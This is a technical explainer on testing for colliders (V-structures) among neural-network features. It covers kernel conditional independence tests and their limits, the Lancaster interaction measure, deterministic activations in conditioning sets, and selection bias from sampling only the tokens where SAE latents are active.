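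The regression settings matter more than the kernel widths for X and Y. If ε or the width for Z is too large, the regression underfits, part of Z's influence stays in the residuals, and the test detects dependence that is not there. If either is too small, the regression overfits and removes real dependence. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed values such as ε = 0.001 work well with one or two conditioning variables.

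### Why no conditional test is safe everywhere

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that conditional independence tests cannot have the guarantee that a permutation test gives HSIC. If a test keeps its false positive rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its power is at most α against every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. This holds at any sample size, even if the variables are restricted to a bounded range.

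*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which conditional independence tests fail. Let Z be a normally distributed variable and D the thirtieth digit after its decimal point. Let X be D plus some noise, and Y be D plus separate noise. Z determines D, so X and Y are independent given Z. But no regression on a realistic sample will find the thirtieth digit, so any test will indicate that X and Y are strongly dependent and that Z does not explain the dependence. Shah and Peters show that every case of real conditional dependence has a conditionally independent counterpart of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from it, so a test that never gives a false positive on the counterparts cannot detect the real cases either.

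In practice, a conditional test relies on an assumption about how smoothly X and Y vary with Z. Training a network doesn't guarantee that smoothness. Activation functions with thresholds produce kinks and jumps, though these are much coarser than variation in the thirtieth decimal place.

The theorem needs Z to be continuous, but X and Y can be discrete. For the simple triple, a researcher can avoid this condition by recording only whether Z is above some threshold, running an HSIC permutation test within each of the two groups, and rejecting independence if either p-value is below α/2. Coarsening a conditioning variable is normally risky, because the discarded information may be what separates X from Y. Here, thresholding can hide a collider but cannot create one. If X and Y are independent and only X affects Z, then Y is independent of the pair (X, Z), and therefore independent of X given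 any function of Z.

### How kernel conditional tests behave in practice

The thirtieth-digit example is contrived, and He and colleagues doubt that it explains why conditional tests fail so often on ordinary data. They trace the failures to the regressions that estimate the conditional averages of X's and Y's kernel features given Z. If a researcher knew the true averages, a version of KCI would have a guaranteed false positive rate, and its power would approach 1 with enough data. The difficulty that Shah and Peters identified therefore comes entirely from estimating those averages.

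Suppose the regressions leave errors $\Delta_X(Z)$ and $\Delta_Y(Z)$. With the plain product as the kernel for X and Y, the statistic under conditional independence no longer centres on zero but on

$$\mathbb{E}\left[k(Z,Z')\,\Delta_X(Z)\Delta_X(Z')\,\Delta_Y(Z)\Delta_Y(Z')\right]$$

where Z′ is an independent copy of Z. Both errors are functions of Z, so they tend to vary together, and the test picks this up as dependence between X and Y. Extra test data makes matters worse unless the regressions improve too: the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the bias stays put. Splitting the sample, with one part for the regressions and another for the test, does not remove it.

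He and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data, with a vector as Z and a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate was 21% when the same coordinate drove both the conditional averages and the dependence they were testing for, and 10% when separate coordinates drove them. With separate coordinates, the test also missed 8% of real dependences. They also report that the published proof of KCI's limiting distribution has a gap in its treatment of estimated regressions, and that Zhang and colleagues agree.

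The kernel on Z is used in the regression, and it also weights the leftover dependence at different values of Z. He and colleagues simulated variables whose correlation given Z follows a sine wave, positive at some values of Z and negative at others, with an average of zero. If the kernel is too wide, the positive and negative correlations cancel out. The generalised covariance measure, the alternative test that Shah and Peters propose, correlates the residuals of X with the residuals of Y over the whole sample, so it averages the correlations to zero and has no power in this case.

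A test that averages the conditional covariance of X and Y over Z cannot detect an exclusive-or V-structure. Let X and Y be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. X and Y are equal when Z = 1 and opposite when Z = −1, so their covariance given Z is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to zero. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) avoids this cancellation because it uses functions of the pair (X, Z), including the product XZ. Here XZ equals Y, so its covariance with Y is 1 for both values of Z.

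Choosing the kernel on Z to maximise power worked for the sine wave when real dependence was present. But with only 200 points for fitting the regressions, this method tended to select kernel widths that amplified regression error, and false positives rose sharply. With 1,000 points, false positives stayed under control at every width.

Newer work reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Sequential* tests evaluate the evidence as data arrive. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents one whose excess false positives stay bounded over a finite run if the estimates of the conditional averages are accurate enough. On synthetic and real benchmarks, it tended to produce substantially fewer false positives than earlier methods at similar power. Exact control of false positives across all distributions is still impossible without assumptions.

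These failures matter less than one might expect from the numbers when the test involves only X, Y and Z. The bias is a product of two regression errors. If X and Y are independent and only X affects Z, then Z carries no information about Y, so the correct regression of Y on Z is flat and easy to estimate. The danger is greatest when the researcher must also condition on a common cause of X and Y, because both regressions then have to estimate a real relationship.

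### The Lancaster interaction

Sejdinovic and colleagues avoid the regressions altogether. They use a quantity that H. O. Lancaster introduced in the 1960s, the three-variable counterpart of $P_{XY} - P_XP_Y$:

$$\Delta_L P = P_{XYZ} - P_{XY}P_Z - P_{XZ}P_Y - P_{YZ}P_X + 2P_XP_YP_Z$$

It is a signed measure, which means it assigns each combination of values a number that may be positive or negative. If any one of the variables is independent of the other two, all of these numbers are zero. For example, when Z is independent of the pair (X, Y), $P_{XYZ}$ equals $P_{XY}P_Z$, so those two terms cancel. $P_{XZ}P_Y$ and $P_{YZ}P_X$ both become $P_XP_YP_Z$ and cancel against the last term.

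The estimate of its squared size is HSIC with one more matrix:

$$\|\Delta_L \hat P\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}\,\tilde M_{ij}$$

With plain products as kernels, this is the square of the third central moment, $\mathbb{E}[(X-\mathbb{E}X)(Y-\mathbb{E}Y)(Z-\mathbb{E}Z)]$. With Gaussian kernels, the population value is zero only if this expectation is also zero when X, Y and Z are replaced by any functions f(X), g(Y) and h(Z). Once the Gram matrices have been computed, the estimate takes on the order of n² operations and requires no matrix inverse or smoothing constant.

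The null hypothesis is that at least one variable is independent of the other two. None of the three possibilities involves conditioning, so permutation works again and the Shah and Peters theorem does not apply. To test whether Z is independent of (X, Y), the researcher shuffles Z alone and leaves each X with its own Y. Shuffling X alone and Y alone tests the other two possibilities. All three tests use the same statistic, but each gives its own p-value. The joint distribution factorises if any of the three hypotheses is true, so the test rejects only if all three p-values are small.

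Sejdinovic and colleagues apply Holm's correction to the three p-values, which at the 5% level requires the smallest to be below 0.0167, the middle one below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Rubenstein, Chwialkowski and Gretton (2016), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes*, show that this is stricter than necessary. If the null is true, at least one of the three hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting that one is at most 5%, so it is enough for each p-value to be below 0.05. A triple with p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 passes under this rule but fails under Holm's. In their simulations, the simpler rule detected more real interactions.

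A rejection means that the three variables are jointly dependent in a way that no factorisation explains. It indicates a V-structure only if X and Y are independent. For example, if X, Y and Z are all copies of one sparse feature W that is active on 10% of inputs, there is no collider, but the interaction is non-zero because the third central moment is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072. Rubenstein and colleagues found a dependence of this kind in real data when they tested the returns of three series of exchange rates between the pound, the dollar and the euro. The Lancaster test correctly rejected, with p-values of zero, because arbitrage makes any two of the rates determine the third. But every pair of series was also dependent, so the rejection is not evidence for or against a collider.

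The method relies heavily on the HSIC test between X and Y. If X and Y share a cause whose effect is too weak for HSIC to detect at the available sample size, and the Lancaster test rejects, the researcher will report a V-structure that may not exist. The permutation scheme controls false claims of joint dependence, but not false claims that X and Y are independent.

### Three colliders worked by hand

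When X and Y are independent, the Lancaster measure is zero exactly when, for every set of values A, the probability that Z falls in A given X and Y is a function of X plus a function of Y. Such a sum contributes nothing to the expectation, because each part is multiplied by a centred function of the other variable, which averages to zero. If the probability can't be written as such a sum for some A, it covaries with some product f(X)g(Y) of centred functions, so the measure can detect the collider.

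In the exclusive-or example, X and Y are independent, each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and Z = XY. Every pair is independent, since knowing X leaves Z equally likely to be +1 or −1. But XYZ = X²Y² = 1 on every input, so $\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = 1$, whereas it would be 0 if all three variables were mutually independent. The Lancaster measure is 1/8 on each of the four combinations that occur and −1/8 on each of the four that do not. This is the matching bell example in another notation, and the Lancaster test can detect the dependence where PC cannot.

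**A sum.** Now let Z = X + Y, with the same fair signs. The effect of X on Z does not depend on Y, so one might expect no interaction. Indeed $\mathbb{E}[XYZ] = \mathbb{E}[X^2Y] + \mathbb{E}[XY^2] = 0$. But the kernel test considers functions of Z too, and one of these is Z² = 2 + 2XY. Its centred version is 2XY, and the average of XY · 2XY is 2. The measure can also be read off directly. At X = Y = 1 and Z = 2 it equals

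$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16} - \tfrac18 - \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac1{16}$$

Although Z is a sum here, the probability that Z = 2 is not additive in the two signs, since it is 1 when both are positive and 0 otherwise. A positive Lancaster test therefore does not show that the effect on Z's value is non-additive, despite the word "interaction", and it supports joint determination only in the weaker sense.

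The Lancaster test can miss a collider. Let X and Y be independent fair binary variables, each 0 or 1, and let Z equal 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.3X + 0.3Y. That probability is a function of X plus a function of Y, so the Lancaster measure is exactly zero, and collecting more data does not help the test detect the collider. Yet both variables affect Z, and conditioning on Z makes them dependent. Among inputs with Z = 1, X is 1 with probability 0.65, and so is Y. If they were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.65² = 0.4225, but the actual probability is 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.40.

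Sejdinovic and colleagues give a different example in which the Lancaster measure is zero although the joint distribution does not factorise. Three binary variables take the values 000 and 111 with probability 0.2 each, and each of the other six combinations has probability 0.1. X and Y are dependent here, so the check for a V-structure would stop before the Lancaster test. In the example with 0.2 + 0.3X + 0.3Y, the check reaches that test and misses a collider that satisfies every usual assumption.

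The test can miss a V-structure in this way only if something besides X and Y influences Z. If X and Y alone determined Z, the probability of each value of Z given X and Y would be 0 or 1. A zero interaction requires that probability to be the sum of a function of X and a function of Y, but if both functions vary, their sum takes at least three different values. So the interaction is never zero when two independent features fully determine Z and both matter. Inside a network, though, Z nearly always has other parents, which act as noise in a three-variable test. For example, the test would miss a feature Z that follows X in some contexts and Y in others, if the context is independent of both.

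The dependence that defines a collider can be much weaker than the two effects that create it. Pairwise tests find the missed collider easily. The correlation between X and Z is 0.3, which a plain correlation test detects four times out of five with about 85 inputs. Within each value of Z, the correlation between X and Y is only −0.1, and detecting it equally often takes about 800 inputs.

### The synthetic experiments

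Sejdinovic and colleagues compared three ways of detecting a V-structure once X and Y are known to be independent: KCI, the Lancaster test, and a factorisation test that uses HSIC. The HSIC test treats a pair such as (X, Y) as one variable, tests whether it is independent of Z, and does the same for the other two groupings. The Lancaster and HSIC tests both used Holm's correction.

X, Y and Z were vectors of dimension p. In both datasets, the entries of X and Y were independent standard normal variables. Only the first coordinates of X, Y and Z were related, and the other p − 1 coordinates were noise.

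- **Dataset A.** The first coordinate of Z has the sign of $X_1Y_1$ and a random size drawn from an exponential distribution. This is exclusive-or with continuous values: every pair of vectors is independent, and only all three together are dependent.
- **Dataset B.** The first coordinate of Z is $X_1^2$, $Y_1^2$ or $X_1Y_1$, each with probability 1/3, plus a little normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. Z depends on X and on Y separately, but more strongly on the pair.

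Sejdinovic and colleagues used 500 samples and dimensions from 1 to 19, with kernel widths set to the median distance and a 5% significance level. HSIC accepted the independence of X and Y at the correct rate in both datasets at every dimension. All the methods lost power as the number of noise coordinates grew, but the Lancaster test lost it more slowly. At higher dimensions it missed fewer V-structures than KCI or the HSIC factorisation test, with the largest difference in dataset A.

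It is less clear how far this result applies to network features. A neuron or an SAE latent is a single number, so p = 1, and the advantage appeared as p grew. The result applies more directly to vector-valued variables, such as a feature's values at all the positions in a layer. Dataset B also favors the Lancaster measure less than it seems to. By the rule for independent X and Y, the branches that copy $X_1^2$ or $Y_1^2$ contribute nothing to the interaction, so the whole signal comes from the one third of samples in which Z is a product. This may be why a simpler statistic, which compares $P_{XYZ}$ with $P_XP_YP_Z$, did better on dataset B at dimensions 1 to 5 when both were used to detect any departure from total independence. The Lancaster statistic did better in the rest of that comparison.

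Rubenstein and colleagues later found a case in which the ranking reverses. They generated 300 time-series datasets of 1,200 observations each at every strength of dependence, and replaced permutation with a resampling method suited to time series. When the sign of XY determined the direction in which Z moved, the Lancaster test could detect much weaker effects than the HSIC factorisation test could. When Z instead moved with X + Y, the HSIC test was more sensitive. The two statistics differ only in whether K and L are centred before they are multiplied together, and Rubenstein and colleagues had no formal explanation for why this changes so much.

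Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so many effects on a network feature are roughly additive. This makes the HSIC version worth running alongside the Lancaster test. The HSIC version also detects the collider with probabilities 0.2 + 0.3X + 0.3Y, because no variable in that example is independent of the other two. A researcher who runs both tests and counts a rejection by either as a detection should halve the significance level for each.

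### More than three variables

A feature may have three or more parents that matter only in combination, as when Z is the parity of three binary features. Lancaster's formula does not extend to this case, because with four variables it can be non-zero even when the distribution factorises, for instance when the variables form two dependent pairs that are independent of each other.

Streitberg's 1990 correction restores the property by summing over every partition of the variables, weighting a partition into r groups by $(-1)^{r-1}(r-1)!$. There are 5 partitions of three variables, 15 of four and 115,975 of ten. For three variables, the sum simplifies to a single product of centred matrices. For four or more, Sejdinovic and colleagues see no such simplification and consider the computation prohibitive in general.

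The number of hypotheses also grows with the number of variables. *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* (2023) turns both measures into permutation tests for any number of variables. For Streitberg's measure, it tests every way of splitting the variables into two blocks, which gives 3 splits for three variables, 7 for four and 511 for ten. Each test holds the larger block fixed and permutes the other. The paper uses the simple correction instead of Holm's.

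Even with three variables, searching takes a lot of computation. A shortlist of 50 candidate parents for one feature Z contains 1,225 pairs, while all 16,384 latents of one SAE would give 134 million. For the shortlist, at three hypotheses per pair and 500 shuffles per hypothesis, the Lancaster test needs about 1.8 million evaluations, each involving n² entries for n inputs. With 10,000 inputs, a single Gram matrix takes up 800 megabytes in double precision.

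Conditional tests have another problem when the aim is to learn a whole graph instead of one triple. Deciding whether two variables are adjacent means looking for a subset of the other variables that separates them, and M other variables have $2^M$ subsets. Amin and Wilson (2024), in *Scalable and Flexible Causal Discovery with an Efficient Test for Adjacency*, prove that this search is NP-hard even for Gaussian variables whose covariances are known exactly, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. They judge that methods built on flexible conditional tests are accurate at small scale but cannot handle more than about 100 variables. Their alternative trains neural networks to search over "soft" subsets, in which noise partly hides each variable. It learned graphs of 1,000 variables, but it gives up formal control of the false positive rate.

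## Conditioning on shared causes when activations are deterministic

A V-structure test starts from two independent candidate parents, X and Y, but few pairs of features in a trained network are independent. X and Y usually depend on the same earlier activations, and the words or pixels behind those activations are also correlated. The usual remedy in causal discovery is to condition on the shared causes, comparing X with Y only among inputs where those causes take the same values. This works when each variable has noise of its own. Activations are deterministic, so conditioning on enough of their causes makes them constant, with no variation left to test.

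### Shared causes in the network and in the data

Suppose X is a latent for French text and Y a latent for accented letters, both in layer 5. If a layer-2 feature that responds to common French words feeds into both, that feature is a common cause inside the network. A researcher can record its activations and condition on them.

Other common causes are in the data. A passage about Paris is more likely than most to contain both "Eiffel" and "Seine", so a latent for one word and a latent for the other are dependent even if no activation affects both. Their common cause is the writer's choice of subject, which may not match any activation exactly. In images, neighbouring pixels are dependent because they tend to show the same object in the same light. Researchers can add further dependence by keeping only certain tokens.

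The writer's choice of subject can affect an activation only through the text. If the researcher records the whole text and treats it as one variable, no unrecorded common cause remains, so causal sufficiency holds exactly. Researchers in medicine or economics can almost never achieve this. But the text also determines every activation, so X and Y do not vary among inputs with the same text.

### Independences that determinism adds

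Determinism doesn't break the simplest V-structure test. Lemeire, Meganck and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring the Causal Decomposition under the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, note that X → Z ← Y keeps its usual pattern when some of the relations have no noise. In the earlier examples, the two coins fully determined whether the bell rang, and they still became dependent once we knew the result. Problems arise when the conditioning set determines X or Y.

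In a chain U → X → Z where X = f(U) and Z has other causes, X is constant once we condition on U, and therefore independent of Z. This independence violates adjacency faithfulness, because an arrow joins X and Z and so U does not d-separate them. The violation occurs for every function f, whereas the contraceptive pill violated faithfulness only if its two effects cancelled exactly.

On this chain, PC disconnects Z. All three pairs are dependent, so PC keeps every edge in the first round. In the next round, X and Z are independent given U because of determinism, and U and Z are independent given X because X separates them. PC therefore removes both of Z's edges and returns only U – X, even though Z depends on both variables. More data does not help, since both independences are exact. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge,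 2023) uses this chain to show that PC is unsound when some relations are deterministic.

The same thing happens in real data. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) ran PC on 3,000 US census records that listed each person's age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted income. Adjusted income is annual income multiplied by a constant, so each determines the other. PC connected the two incomes to each other but not to age, sex or occupation.

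Lemeire and colleagues call U and X "information equivalent" with respect to Z, because once we know either one, the other adds no information about Z. We then cannot tell from observational data which of them affects Z directly. In a transformer, we cannot tell from the order of computation either, because U can affect Z through the residual stream without going through X.

### A separation rule for deterministic nodes

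Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to cover these cases in the late 1980s. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 1988, reissued 2013) calls the rule ID-separation, and later work calls it D-separation, with a capital D. A set S blocks a path if it does so under ordinary d-separation, or if S functionally determines a node on the path, including either endpoint. The second condition has to exempt colliders in S, because every set determines its own members and conditioning on a collider would otherwise never open a path. In the chain above, U determines X, so U blocks the single-arrow path X → Z.

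*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes a way to apply the rule. The method goes through the graph in order and replaces the outgoing arrows of each deterministic node outside S with arrows from that node's parents. It then tests for separation in the new graph. In a forward pass with nothing held fixed, every arrow in the new graph runs directly from a token to a feature. Separation then guarantees independence only for pairs of features that depend on different tokens, where one feature's tokens are independent of the other's.

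Geiger and Pearl (1990), in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks*, report that D-separation finds the independences implied by the graph and its list of deterministic nodes, in time proportional to the number of arrows. These independences hold whatever the functions are, but particular functions can add others. For example, if X = 2U, then X also determines U, so conditioning on the effect fixes its cause. Something similar is true of a whole language model.

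### Conditioning on too much

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the activation vector at the last token almost surely identifies the entire prompt. The theorem covers transformers that predict the next token, have smooth activation functions and start from random weights. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights land in with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They also prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

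They then compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same vector. Two prompts could still share a vector if the weights are quantised, the activation function has a kink, or two tokens have identical embeddings. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions.

One residual stream vector therefore determines the prompt and every activation at every position up to that token. Conditioning on it controls for all the common causes of X and Y at once, but also makes X, Y and Z constant. Every independence test then passes, even when one feature strongly affects the other.

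With a finite sample, the result depends on KCI's regression step. The full vector determines X and Y, so a perfect regression would leave residuals of zero, and any nonzero residual is regression error. If X and Y are both strongly curved functions of the same directions in the stream, a regression that is too smooth will make related errors for both, and the test will report a dependence. This is a more realistic case of the thirtieth-digit problem.

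In principle, a single neuron can identify the prompt as surely as the whole vector does, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length and the neuron may take a different value on each. Conditioning on the exact value of such a neuron, or of Z, would leave nothing to vary. In practice, a kernel test compares inputs with similar values, so "independent given U" is a claim about inputs whose values of U are close, and the researcher decides how close. SAE latents are less of a problem because they are exactly zero on most inputs. A version of Z that records only whether it exceeds a threshold is also less of a problem.

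### Three fair inputs

A small example shows both sides of the dilemma. Let $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ be independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

$$X = U_1 + U_2, \qquad Y = U_2 + U_3, \qquad Z = XY$$

X and Y jointly determine Z in the stronger sense, and they share the cause $U_2$. Their covariance equals the variance of $U_2$, 1/4, and their correlation is 0.5. With about 30 inputs, a correlation test would detect this correlation four times out of five. The V-structure check would then stop, even though Z is a real collider.

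When $U_2$ is fixed at 0, X equals $U_1$ and Y equals $U_3$, so they are independent and both still vary. Among the inputs with Z = 0, (X, Y) is equally likely to be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), and the covariance is −1/9. When $U_2$ is fixed at 1, X and Y are each 1 or 2. If Z = 2, the only possible pairs are (1,2) and (2,1), so X determines Y. Conditioning on Z therefore makes X and Y dependent for either value of $U_2$, as expected at a collider. The Lancaster test can also detect the collider, since the third central moment of X, Y and Z is 1/16 for both values of $U_2$.

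If all three inputs are fixed, X, Y and Z are constants. Every covariance is zero, and a search for edges would find none.

| Held fixed | Variance of X | Variance of Y | Covariance | Relation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | correlation 0.5 |
| $U_1$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | correlation 0.71 |
| $U_1$, $U_3$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | correlation 1 |
| $U_2$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | independent, both vary |
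| $U_1$, $U_2$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | X is constant |
| $U_1$, $U_2$, $U_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | both are constant |

The two remaining subsets, $U_3$ alone and $U_2$ with $U_3$, mirror rows in the table. The test works for only one of the eight subsets. Conditioning on $U_1$ makes the problem worse because it removes variation unique to X and leaves the shared variation.

Skipping the independence check and testing only for dependence given Z does not solve this problem. Suppose a feature Z′ switches on when X = 2, so Y has no effect on it. Among inputs where Z′ is off, Y averages 1/2 when X = 0 and 1 when X = 1. X and Y are dependent given Z′ only because they share $U_2$, and conditioning on $U_2$ as well removes the dependence.

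Conditioning on an imperfect recording of the shared cause often fails to remove the dependence it creates. If the only available latent, W, matches $U_2$ on 90% of inputs, conditioning on W leaves a covariance of 0.09 and a correlation of about 0.26. A correlation test would usually detect that with about 110 inputs. Feature absorption and splitting can both produce latents like W.

### What the conditioning set has to achieve

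In general, the researcher needs a recorded set S for which

$$X \perp Y \mid S, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X \mid S) > 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S) > 0$$

where the two variances are positive for at least some of the same values of S. The independence is the premise of the V-structure test. The variances matter because a constant X passes every test of independence from Z, whether or not it affects Z.

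X is a function of the input, so among inputs with the same S, X can vary only if some part of the input still varies. If that part also affected Y, X and Y would generally be dependent. So X and Y each need a source of variation that doesn't affect the other, and these two sources ($U_1$ and $U_3$ in the example) have to be independent given S. S would be useless if it captured these sources as well as everything X and Y share.

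S can account for a shared cause without containing it, if S determines that cause. Li and colleagues, following the philosopher Clark Glymour, list two ways determinism creates independences that the graph does not show. In the first, S determines X or Y, as in the chain. In the second, S determines a different set that separates them. If the shared cause is a part-of-speech feature and the token determines the part of speech, conditioning on the token accounts for the shared cause as well as conditioning on the feature does. But it also fixes everything else the token determines, which may leave X or Y with no variation.

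A suitable S may not exist even when every variable is recorded. Let $U_1$ and $U_3$ be independent fair bits, let W be 1 if at least one of them is 1, and let X = $U_1$ + W and Y = $U_3$ + W. W is the only direct input that X and Y share. But W is also a common effect of $U_1$ and $U_3$, so conditioning on it makes them dependent, as hearing the bell did with the coins, and X and Y remain dependent too. Conditioning on $U_1$ as well removes the dependence only by making X constant. No subset of the three variables makes X and Y independent while letting both vary. In a network, a shared feature that summarises several tokens can easily behave like W. For example, conditioning on a latent for the topic of a passage removes some of the dependence that comes from the writer's choice of subject, but may create other dependence between the words that activate the latent.

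Nor is it safe to search a large dictionary for any set that happens to make X and Y independent. Let $U_1$ to $U_4$ be independent normal variables with variance 1, with X and Y defined as in the three-input example, and suppose the dictionary contains a feature

$$V = U_1 + 2U_2 + U_3 + \sqrt{3}\,U_4$$

X and Y are exactly independent given V, and each keeps half its variance. But if Z = X + $U_4$, the correlation between Y and Z given V is −0.81, although Y does not affect Z, so the test would falsely detect a collider. Exact independence requires the coefficients to match exactly, but a finite sample cannot distinguish a near match from an exact one, and a search over thousands of latents has many chances to find a near match. Researchers should choose S before looking at Z, using variables they have reason to think cause X and Y.

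### How likely a suitable set is in a wide residual stream

X and Y are each computed from the residual stream using a weight vector, $w_X$ and $w_Y$ respectively. To a linear approximation, their covariance given S is $w_X^\top \Sigma_S\, w_Y$, where $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the residual stream given S. Training doesn't force this quantity to be zero, so exact independence given S would be a coincidence unless X and Y depend on separate parts of the input.

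Approximate independence is more plausible, because unrelated directions in a wide space are nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2 Small the stream has 768 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If the remaining variation were equally large in every direction, that would also be the typical correlation between X and Y. A correlation test needs about 6,000 inputs to detect a correlation this small four times out of five. For the same pair of features, the test would therefore usually accept independence with 1,000 inputs and reject it with 50,000. It makes more sense to set a tolerable level of dependence beforehand, and to report the remaining correlation and the share of each parent's variance that S leaves unexplained.

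This estimate is optimistic for the pairs researchers would most want to test. Features that look like joint causes of Z tend to be related in meaning, so they are unlikely to read random directions. The chances are better if X and Y are at different token positions, with Y later, because Y can then depend on tokens that X cannot. X still needs some variation from earlier tokens that does not reach Y, which is more likely in early layers, before attention has mixed many positions. Otherwise, researchers can intervene to randomise the activations, which removes the confounding directly.

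Researchers who condition on SAE latents instead of the whole vector are in effect relying on unrecorded parts of the stream to act as noise. Those parts do keep X and Y from becoming constant, but to be noise in the standard sense, the part that reaches X would also have to be independent of S and of the part that reaches Y. An SAE's reconstruction error is unlikely to meet these conditions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the input activation predicts a large fraction of the error vector, and that a linear projection of the activation accurately predicts the error's size. The error must be some function of the activation, since the SAE adds no randomness, but a simple linear relationship suggests that the error contains structure that later features can depend on. X and Y may well depend on the same structure.

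Conditioning on every latent in a layer fixes the reconstruction $\hat h$, so features computed from that layer can vary only through the error $\varepsilon$. The test would then examine how X and Y respond to what the SAE failed to capture rather than to its features. A small S, with a few well-measured common causes, leaves more ordinary variation in X and Y, which the researcher can test for independence.

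### Methods built for deterministic relations

Several discovery methods allow for deterministic relations. Each replaces the missing noise with another assumption, and these assumptions fit networks to different degrees.

Li and colleagues' method, DGES, first finds the smallest groups of variables in which some variables determine another, then runs a greedy search over graphs, and finally searches exhaustively within the groups and their neighbours. During the greedy search, it ignores any independence it finds when the conditioning set determines one of the two variables being tested. A researcher testing a single triple can apply the same rule by first checking how well S predicts X and Y, and disregarding the test if either prediction is nearly perfect.

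DGES replaces faithfulness with two weaker assumptions. It assumes that determinism is the only source of extra independences, and that the true graph is sparser than every alternative that satisfies the Markov condition, apart from graphs that imply the same independences. The sparsity assumption is doubtful in a transformer, where few of the virtual weights between layers are exactly zero. DGES also assumes causal sufficiency, and its guarantee does not cover arrows between variables that belong to deterministic groups. If the researcher records the whole input, every activation belongs to a deterministic group, so the guarantee covers none of the arrows between features. The features are no longer functions of one another if the researcher records less, but then causal sufficiency fails.

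Lemeire and colleagues instead use simplicity to choose between U and X when both carry the same information about Z. They take the variable with the simpler relation to Z as the direct cause, assuming that relations do not get simpler along a causal path. In tests on 100 simulated datasets, with all independences assumed to be correctly identified, the method was right 86% of the time for polynomial functions but only 51% of the time for quadratics and square roots, which can cancel each other out. It cannot distinguish between two variables related by an invertible linear function, because both contain the same information in the same form. This is a serious limitation in neural networks, where the residual stream carries many features forward almost unchanged.

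Using vector-valued variables, as Ninad and colleagues recommend, avoids the choice. If U and X belong to the same vector, PC never conditions on one while testing the other, so it no longer loses the connection to Z that way. The result shows that the vector affects Z, but not which of its components does.

In *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) allow for both determinism and hidden common causes. In their model, each variable is a linear combination of earlier variables and independent background sources, and a source may feed into several variables. They assume that an effect always contains at least one source that its direct cause lacks, and that a method such as independent component analysis can recover how the sources mix, which is possible if the sources are not normally distributed. One of their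 conditions for identifying the graph is that a possible parent has a "unique component", a source that does not feed directly into any other possible parent of the same variable. This is close to requiring that X and Y each have variation of their own. But the linear model excludes Z = XY and every other case of joint determination in the stronger sense.

Günther and colleagues deal with hidden causes that are constant within a dataset, such as the altitude of a river catchment, by conditioning on a variable that labels the dataset. The label determines the hidden causes but not the measurements, which vary within each dataset. With a simple partial correlation test, conditioning on the label amounts to subtracting each dataset's average from its measurements.

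A researcher could do the same with documents. Conditioning on a document's label holds its language, author and overall subject fixed, while X and Y still vary from token to token. This addresses some of the common causes in the data that no activation measures exactly. Each document must supply many tokens, because a label attached to a single token would determine every activation again. Subtracting each document's averages removes only differences in level, so X and Y remain dependent if some documents make both more variable. Günther and colleagues can also handle hidden causes that change over time, such as large-scale weather, by conditioning on the time step, but only if those causes follow the same course in every dataset. Hidden causes that vary within a document usually differ between documents, so this approach does not remove them. They include phrases such as "New York", where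 one word predicts the next, and any unrecorded feature that both X and Y depend on at the same token.

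## Sampling activations and controlling false discoveries

After fixing a triple and a conditioning set, a researcher must choose which tokens to record. Keeping only tokens where at least one of the studied latents is active can by itself determine the test's result. Researchers may be inclined to do this because an SAE latent is inactive on nearly every token.

### Selecting active tokens

Researchers often study a feature through the inputs that activate it. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) labeled the latents of their Llama-3.1-8B SAEs by giving GPT-4o the 20 contexts that activated each latent most strongly. This is reasonable for describing a feature, but if a V-structure test uses only tokens on which Z fires, it conditions on the collider.

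Suppose X and Y fire independently, each on half of all tokens, like the two fair coins, and Z fires whenever at least one of them does, like the bell. Both parents then fire on 1/3 of Z's active tokens. Each parent fires on 2/3 of those tokens, so under independence both would fire on 4/9. The correlation is −0.5, which a test would usually detect with about 30 tokens. A researcher who sampled only Z's active tokens would conclude that X and Y are dependent and stop, even though Z is a collider. X and Y would be negatively dependent in this sample however they were related in the full data, because the selection removes every token on which both are inactive.

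If Z fires only when both parents do, X and Y are active on every selected token, and there is no variation left to test.

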